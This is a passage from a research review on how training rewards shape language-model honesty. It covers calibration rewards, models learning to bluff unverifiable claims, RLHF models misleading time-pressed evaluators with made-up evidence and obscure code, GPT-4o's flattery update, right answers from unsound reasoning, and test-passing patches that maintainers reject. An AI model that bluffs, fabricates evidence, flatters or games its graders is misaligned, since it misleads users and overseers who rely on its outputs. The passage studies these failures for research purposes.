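| HotpotQA | None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
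| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (starting model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary training hurts calibration, but their results show this only on tasks outside the training set. On HotpotQA, training for correctness reduced the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.37. The model still hadn't learned to express doubt. It was right 63% of the time with an error of 0.37, so it must have claimed nearly 100% confidence on almost everything. By the same arithmetic, the starting model's average confidence was about 93%. The error fell because confidence was already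 far too high and accuracy rose closer to it. On other tasks, where accuracy barely rose, the error grew.

The model rewarded only for correctness was asked to state its confidence only in the later test, not during training. The reward can't have directly favoured confident statements, so the extra confidence must be a side effect of training on other text.

Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy by less than one point on either training task. The improvement came mostly from the reward, since asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues removed that reasoning from the model trained with the Brier score, its error was still only 0.09. On other tasks, though, the model trained with the Brier score had a large error of 0.21, so it learned to judge itself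 well mainly on the kind of question it had practised.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rewards, using three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Eight of the rewards give a model no reason to misstate its confidence, but they differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The trained models mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as expected from their reward, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence. The one exception was a Qwen model on a hard mathematics set, where many answers had an invalid format.

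In these runs the models stated a confidence during training, but the reward depended only on correctness. The covariance rule may explain why their confidence rose anyway. If a model is even slightly more confident when it is right, its confidence correlates with reward, so training raises its confidence on every answer, including the wrong ones.

Calibration rewards can also lead a model to give answers it can tell are wrong. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score. Honest confidence then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On such a question, a model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues found this happening with a Qwen model, whose accuracy on the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA was 9.6% with the doubled weight and 21.0% under the correctness-only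 reward. On the hard mathematics set, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with confidence 0, which is perfectly calibrated if the grader marks "Unknown" as wrong.

### When a bluff pays better than a proof

All these rewards depend on being able to check the answer. In some tasks a program can check only one of two possible answers. For example, a model that reports a bug in a piece of code can supply an input that makes the code fail, and running the code will confirm the bug. But tests can't prove that code is correct, because a bug may appear only on inputs that nobody tried.

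Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward for such a task trains a model to bluff. Most of their experiments use logic puzzles, each with facts, rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model must either say that the goal is derivable and prove it, or say that it is underivable and list everything that does follow from the facts. A checker could verify both kinds of answer, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims that a goal was derivable, to imitate a code reviewer's claim that a program is correct.

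Their reward pays 1 for a valid proof, b for "derivable" without one, r for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for "underivable" with an invalid list. On an underivable puzzle, "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest answer earns r only if the model gets the list right. If it does so with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average. A group-relative step therefore favours honesty when pr exceeds b, which we can write as

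p r / b > 1.

In one comparison, the reward for an honest answer with a valid list (r) was 1.39 times the reward for a bluff (b). The starting model produced valid lists 66% of the time, so its honest answers earned on average 0.92 times as much as a bluff (p r/b). Before this training, the model answered honestly on 94.2% of underivable puzzles. In three runs with different random seeds, that share fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40, then partly recovered, to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps.

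Bottman and Oblomkov next gave the same starting model extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. Its success rate rose to 77%, so under the same payoffs as before, an honest answer earned about 0.64 and the ratio was 1.07. In all three runs that started from this model, honesty stayed at 67% or more and ended between 78% and 82%. The higher success rate may not explain the whole difference, because the extra training had also made the model's answers on derivable puzzles more consistent.

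Those puzzles matter because "derivable" is the right answer to them, and an update that makes the model say it more often there also makes it say so on underivable ones. The full condition for a step to increase honesty is

p r / b > 1 + κ,

where p now gives more weight to puzzles on which the model still gives both answers. The extra term is

κ = s · (Wₒ c) / (Wₜ b).

Here c is how much more reward the right answer gets than the wrong one on derivable puzzles. Wₒ and Wₜ measure how undecided the model still is on derivable and underivable puzzles, respectively. The factor s measures how strongly an update on a derivable puzzle changes answers to underivable ones, relative to an update on another underivable puzzle. On an easier set of puzzles, s was 1.03, so an update on either kind moved the answers to both almost equally.

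At the start of training on those easier puzzles, 1 + κ was about 3.7, far above the ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 in some of the runs. Honesty in those runs fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%. As the model settled on the derivable puzzles, Wₒ shrank, κ shrank with it, and honesty rose again to between 94% and 98%. An early fall in honesty therefore doesn't always mean that the reward will eventually favour bluffs.

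#### Why checking matters

A lottery control separated the effect of checking from the effect of average reward. It did not use the list, but gave a reward of r for an "underivable" answer at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At the start, an honest answer therefore received the same average reward as it did under the checker. In the comparison with the ratio of 0.92, all three lottery runs ended with honesty at 0.2% or less, well below the checked runs.

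Under the checker, better lists get a model more reward, so its success rate, p, rises during training. Honesty can recover if p r/b passes 1 before the honest answers disappear. This is the race in the paper's title. On the easier puzzles, four checked runs began with p r/b at 0.95. Their success rates rose from 77% to about 86%, and all four recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Another comparison matched nine checked runs that started below 1 with nine lottery runs. Five of the checked runs finished at least 60% honest, while all nine lottery runs finished at 20% or below.

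The starting success rate was a good guide to final honesty across seven combinations of task and model, including code review and school mathematics. No run that started with p r/b above 1 ended at 20% honesty or below. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the threshold estimates rest on only one run on each side. For the two code models, the experiments only narrow the threshold to between 0.95 and 2.

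#### Paying too much for honesty

Raising r doesn't always help. The reward was meant to stop the two code models from calling faulty programs correct, but the updates that taught them to report bugs in faulty programs also made them more likely to report bugs in correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements taken before training that this would become a problem at a ratio of about 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct, although they also caught 93% and 87% of the faulty programs.

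A penalty for wrong answers can have a similar effect. In the school mathematics experiment, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and negative for a wrong answer. The starting model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 9 points, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems and saying "I don't know" to the rest. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. Neither penalty would harm a model that could tell exactly which problems it would get right. This model couldn't tell well enough, so the larger penalty trained it to say "I don't know" even to problems it could solve.

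#### What the model still represents

A model that starts bluffing may no longer represent what is true, or it may only have stopped reporting it. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to the starting model for the easier puzzles, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given a random pair of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

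The collapsed models therefore still represented the difference between derivable and underivable goals. But their activations had shifted, and the probe at its original cutoff classed 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models' own answers did. A developer relying on that cutoff would have missed much of the bluffing. In the models that stayed honest or recovered, the probe was at least 91% accurate without adjustment.

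### People as graders

A person judging work under time pressure also rewards claims without fully checking them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training optimises for such judgments. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without being told which were which.

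For each reading question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task: a specialised one trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. In a trial, people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

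In all three experiments, people approved of more outputs after training, but accuracy barely improved. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
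| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. They used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it. The work they had to judge did change. The reading model had made up evidence before training too, but afterward the made-up evidence was more believable and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

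Despite the word "mislead", the experiment doesn't show that the models tried to deceive anyone. Selection for whatever gets past a hurried reader would produce the same result. The reading evaluators did only a little better than chance before training, with error rates above 40% on a choice between two answers. The study is good evidence about graders who lack the time to check, but weaker evidence about expert graders. The models are also small and old by current standards.

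Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than chance. This doesn't contradict the result on logic puzzles, because the two probes were built differently. Wen and colleagues' probe was built from a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, a method that had worked on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe to the same kind of puzzle they later tested it on.

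Later work, including the rent-seeking experiments and the sign test for sycophancy, suggests that what a model learns depends heavily on the particular grader.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because users who enjoy praise may well give it a thumbs-up. But the company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

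### Outcome grading or particular payoffs

In these experiments, changing the reward greatly reduced dishonesty, even though the new rewards still depended only on the finished output. The dishonesty therefore comes from particular rewards rather than from grading finished work in general. Damani and colleagues removed most of the overconfidence on the training task by scoring confidence as well as correctness, while keeping the same starting model, questions and training method. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs and lists, their models stayed at least 90% honest throughout training. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true rather than apparent correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

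The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Developers use it because it is simple and raises accuracy. Better rewards require more information for grading. Damani and colleagues needed an answer key to score confidence, and Wen and colleagues had full test suites and answers from readers who had no time limit. Such information isn't available for much of the work that people give to language models.

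When a developer has to reward a claim that no program can verify, the condition p r/b > 1 limits how large that reward can be. If a checked answer receives a reward of 1 and the model can produce a valid one 66% of the time, an unchecked claim should receive less than 0.66, and less still early in training, when κ is large. The developer should measure that success rate on the model being trained, because a reward that is safe for a strong model may teach a weaker one to bluff.

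## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

A program that compares a final answer with a key gives a faulty derivation the same reward as a valid one if both end at the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training example in which four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The question asks for the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so nothing the model concluded from the weighing was justified. It still gave the correct answer, 2, and earned the full reward.

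Checking against the answer key also fails to detect a patched derivation, in which the model gets stuck, guesses the result and writes the remaining steps to fit. In both cases training reinforces the bad steps along with the answer. The harm depends on how often faulty reasoning leads to a right answer.

### The odds of a lucky answer

Ye and colleagues analyse this with two numbers. Write v for the share of a model's attempts that are sound, and ε for the probability that an unsound attempt still gives the right answer. If sound attempts always succeed, the share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is

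(1 − v)ε / (v + (1 − v)ε).

If half the attempts are sound and half are blind guesses, 33% of right answers are lucky guesses when there are two options, 20% when there are four, and 0.1% when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME.

A model can reach the right numerical answer through unsound reasoning by spotting a pattern in a few small cases or making two errors that cancel. This makes ε, the chance that an unsound attempt gets the right answer, higher than it would be with random guessing. Unsound reasoning also accounts for a larger share of right answers on harder problems, where fewer attempts are sound. If only 5% of attempts are sound and ε is 0.1, about two thirds of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. A proof problem states the conclusion, so every attempt can end with it, and a grader has to read the argument.

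In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared tasks with many possible answers and tasks with few. On MATH-500 problems, which have many, they found hardly any right answers with invalid reasoning. They then had models pick the better of two responses and explain the choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its explanation was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the explanations counted as flawed may have been reasonable, since Wang and colleagues included any that missed the main points a human critic had made.

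A model can also reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question through unsound reasoning. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misread two magnets as attracting each other when like poles were facing, and still picked the right option. Wang and colleagues note that developers often drop multiple-choice questions from mathematics training data or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer itself.

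### Right answers that fail inspection

For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 olympiad-type problems line by line. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The final answer was right on 117 problems (80.1%), but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) had sound reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right but justified none of them.

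A solution failed if any step lacked justification, and one of the listed faults was generalising from a few examples. This strict standard is fair for olympiad work, where contestants must prove their answers and can often guess them from small cases. But Guo and colleagues did not check solutions the same models produced before reinforcement learning, so their result provides little evidence about what caused the gap.

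Early tests of proof-writing gave even worse results. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded 11 leading models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model earned more than 30% of the points, and most earned less than 5%. But by July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written International Mathematical Olympiad proofs worth 35 of 42 points, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded five models on the same contest and gave no points to a proof missing any essential step. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs with the two agent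 programs tested.

Rewards based only on answers may not have caused this improvement. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) scored 30 points with the open system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, but they had trained two of its three models specifically for olympiad mathematics, and the system checked and revised its own drafts.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) with GRPO on school mathematics problems, varying only the reward. They rewarded the final answer, the share of steps that matched a reference solution, or a weighted mix of the two. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions and, for 45 of them, checked whether the written reasoning was logically valid.

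| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 0.56 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 |

The answer-only reward seems to have lowered validity, and the mixed reward seems to have prevented the decline. But with 45 questions, the gap between 0.40 and 0.60 is nine questions and the gap between 0.40 and 0.56 is seven, so chance could account for much of either. The starting model's accuracy is also a poor baseline, because Palandye and colleagues measured it without asking for reasoning. The clearest result is in the last row, where rewarding steps alone produced the most right answers and the least valid reasoning, because the model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves.

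Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's reasoning was enough to derive its answer and whether the answer depended on that reasoning, which is slightly different from testing soundness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They then deleted the answer from the model's reasoning and had a second model work it out, once with the puzzle in view and once without. If both attempts agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. They also cut the reasoning short at various points to see whether the model's answer changed, and found that the answer came to depend less on the reasoning on 19 tasks.

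Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended near zero, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so earning the reward probably didn't require the reasoning. Low sufficiency means that a reader can't check the argument, but an argument with a false step can still have high sufficiency if it points clearly to an answer.

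### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

A different Wen from the one who studied misled evaluators makes the case on the other side. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for right answers favours sound reasoning even though nobody grades the reasoning. Their argument follows from the covariance rule. Let q be 1 for a sound attempt and 0 for an unsound one, and let α be the probability that a sound attempt gives the right answer. The average of q is v, the average of qR is vα, and the average reward is vα + (1 − v)ε. So

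Cov(q, R) = vα − v(vα + (1 − v)ε) = v(1 − v)(α − ε).

This is positive whenever α is greater than ε, that is, when sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues assume this condition and prove that group-relative training makes sound reasoning more likely when the groups are large.

The condition is easy to meet, since a complete and correct argument nearly always ends in the right answer. It can fail when the answer key is wrong, because a sound derivation then earns no reward and only a mistaken one can. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically meaningless. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias from pretraining may happen to produce right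 answers, and that training can then strengthen it.

Even when the condition holds, the effect can be weak. If v is close to 0, as it may have been on Guo and colleagues' IMO problems, training has almost no sound reasoning to reinforce. If ε is close to α, unsound reasoning receives nearly as much reward as sound reasoning.

The theorem also does not show that training makes lucky answers a smaller share of right answers. In the four-option example, half the attempts were sound and 20% of right answers were lucky. Sound and lucky answers earn the same reward, so in the idealised picture their ratio never changes. Training raises the share of sound attempts from 50% to 80% and no further, and 20% of right answers are still lucky. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) argues that many models can earn the maximum reward for answers, including some with incoherent reasoning, and that a small extra reward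 can determine which of them training produces.

In actual training, lucky answers seem to become rarer. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout training, probably because updates carry over between problems and a sound method works on the next problem more often than a lucky guess does. But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed.

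The improvement extended to some new problems, including those in AIME 2025, which appeared after the starting model's training data ended. With enough attempts, the starting model could match the trained one on AIME 2025 when only the final answer counted. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts each. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics questions.

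Ye and colleagues' figures suggest that answer-only training improved reasoning in the model they tested, although the researchers argue that it does not do so reliably. A Claude model acting as judge found flawed reasoning in 26% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's right answers before training and in 8% after ordinary GRPO. The two figures come from different samples of problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings.

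Yeadon and colleagues found that recent frontier models very rarely reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 of the physics questions, and combined physicists' checks with model reviews to locate the first false step in each. Of these, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. In eight of those 24, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it later. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions had a substantive error in the argument for the answer.

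In one of the two, the question was partly about whether a mute moves a violin's resonance frequency up or down. The model based its answer of "down" on a fall in amplitude, but the frequency also falls. In the other, the model counted the values below 14 in a series. It wrongly treated two of them as identical, but they were 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. Yeadon and colleagues had excluded multiple-choice questions to limit guessing, but a direction and a small count are still easy to get right by luck.

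### Why the measurements differ

The measured share of right answers with a flaw ranges from 8% to 50%, and on MATH-500 it is close to zero.

| Study | Task and models | What counted as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Olympiad-type problems, two models from 2025 | Any error or unjustified step | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing the better of two responses, three models | An explanation that misses a human critic's main points | 26–44% |
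| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics, one small model before and after training | Any flaw that a judge model found | 26%, then 8% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics, three models from 2026 | Any false statement, but not a missing justification | 16% |

Much of the disagreement is about what "sound" means. Guo and colleagues failed a solution for an unproved step, while Yeadon and colleagues let a plausible claim stand without proof. If we count only failures in the argument that supports the answer, Yeadon and colleagues' 16% falls to 1.3%, two of 154 solutions. Even with written rules, their physicists and model reviewers agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with research proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers of First Proof, a test of AI systems,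 accepted proofs with minor flaws that an author could easily fix, and that a few borderline cases left the final scores uncertain.

The task and the model's strength explain more of the variation in how often models reach correct answers by unsound reasoning. These lucky answers are common when there are only two options or when the model can rarely solve the problem properly, and rare when a capable model has to produce an exact number. Stronger models solve more problems properly, so their correct answers should be lucky less often, but none of these studies tested old and new models on the same problems under the same rules.

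On balance, the evidence suggests that for mathematics with exact answers, answer-only training makes reasoning sounder, but more slowly than it makes answers right. The evidence that it makes reasoning less sound comes from a very small model on 45 questions and from puzzles that a model can solve without written reasoning.

### Rewarding the steps

An obvious remedy is a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps as well as the answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit. Ye and colleagues saw this exploitation when they added the average score from a step-grading model to the answer reward. Solutions grew long and repetitive, and average accuracy across five mathematics tests was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for the answer reward alone. For a Llama model, it was 15.7%,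 compared with 23.6%.

Using the step scores only to choose training examples worked better. This method generates extra solutions, drops those with correct answers but poorly scored steps, and trains on the rest with the ordinary answer reward. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that step scores can favour fluent but incorrect work, and that they help more when used only to rank solutions with the same outcome.

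Other ways of combining the two rewards also work. *PRIME* (2026) required consistent reasoning as well as a right answer, and an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7%. This suggests that rewarding lucky answers had limited accuracy, although accuracy doesn't measure how sound the reasoning became. When Yu and colleagues added their sufficiency score to the reward, sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the puzzle into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they deleted such restatements before scoring.

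Developers should be careful about showing a step-grading model the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without the certified answer. Having the answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but brought no detectable improvement when the final answer was right. A grader with the key can therefore look much better at checking reasoning while still missing the faulty reasoning behind correct answers, which a process reward should catch.

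### Proofs that a program can check

In some fields a program can check the argument as well as the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) does this for logic problems by scoring a submitted proof separately from the answer. A model that correctly answers that a claim is neither provable nor refutable can earn credit for the answer but not for a proof, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

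Mathematicians use a program called Lean to check proofs written in a formal language. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier results. If a model earns a reward only when Lean accepts its proof, ε is effectively zero and soundness becomes part of the score. Someone still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what the mathematician meant, because a model can earn full reward for proving an easier theorem that someone wrote down by mistake.

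Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a system called Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one of the Erdős problems solved in this period, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

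A proof that checks hundreds of cases and a proof built on one clear idea get the same reward if Lean accepts both. By the covariance rule, training will make proofs clearer only if clear proofs pass more often, but a long series of small mechanical steps may be easier for a model to get through Lean. Mathematicians also read a proof to learn why a theorem is true, so checking soundness with Lean may still leave readability and insight unmeasured.

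## Code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

A test suite runs parts of a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Like Lean, it doesn't measure clarity, so a function that reads dates can pass whether it has ten plain lines or three hundred tangled ones.

Besides readable code, a maintainer wants a narrow change, because every unrelated line takes time to review and may break something. The change should come with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. It should also fit the project, for example by calling an existing helper function instead of adding another that does the same job.

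*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task in a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to send them all through one new function, LOG_WARNING(), which adds a prefix and prints to the standard error stream. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. This flaw alone was enough to reject the patch under the maintainer's criteria.

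Maintainers sometimes object to code for reasons that have little to do with how it is written. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests (proposed changes) that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 and collected the maintainers' reasons. Running the code could have exposed some of the problems, such as 64 incorrect fixes and 42 changes that failed to build. Recognizing others requires knowledge of the project. Maintainers saw no value in 92 changes, and another 76 duplicated an open pull request. Some objections weren't judgments on the code. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, and in 117 they said only that the change looked AI-generated.

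### Maintainers' decisions on passing patches

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with reviewers' judgments. In a pilot from August 2025, described in METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

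Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one was missing part of the core function. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make each mergeable. Patches that failed the tests had the documentation, formatting and testing problems about as often, so these qualities may vary independently of whether the code works, but four patches are far too few to settle that. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects set unusually high standards.

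METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had accepted 265 of the patches and rejected 31. METR included the rejected patches to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that this had happened on only one of the 27 tasks involved.

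The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same set of tasks, all of which the projects had already merged. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so a fair comparison has to allow for the fact that even merged patches can fail a second review.

METR makes this adjustment by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because the human patches all pass the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 26 points before the adjustment and 10 after.

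Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after we allow for their inconsistency.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch arbitrarily as a good human one. It could be off in either direction. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some of them, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse than they should. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although every passing patch in the pilot had inadequate testing. A real review would probably have been harsher on the models for this.

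The maintainers may also have rejected nearly finished work over small matters of taste. To check, METR had them rate how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The models' scores by the same standard were still only about half their test scores, so small objections to nearly finished work can't explain most of the gap.

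#### Reasons for rejection

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two reasons concern bugs that the tests missed, so those rejections are evidence of errors in the grader, like the incomplete test suites that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rather than of an unmeasured quality. The 24.2 points are therefore too large an estimate of what tests leave out by design.

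Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed and had only quality problems. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

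#### A fragile trend

The gap may also have been growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the largest source of reviewers, the trend went the other way. Five models are too few to show much about a trend, and METR calls this part of its evidence weak. The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, since the gap appeared in all three projects.

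The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automated style checks that their projects normally run. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old.

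### Code that an agent has to extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily an agent's code can be changed later, which a benchmark made of separate bug fixes never does. Agents build a program and then repeatedly extend their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, fix what it finds, and support three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around the quirks of Python will have to redo much of it.

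The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests. At each new checkpoint, it gets the code from the previous checkpoint but not the earlier conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They first give each function f a mass,

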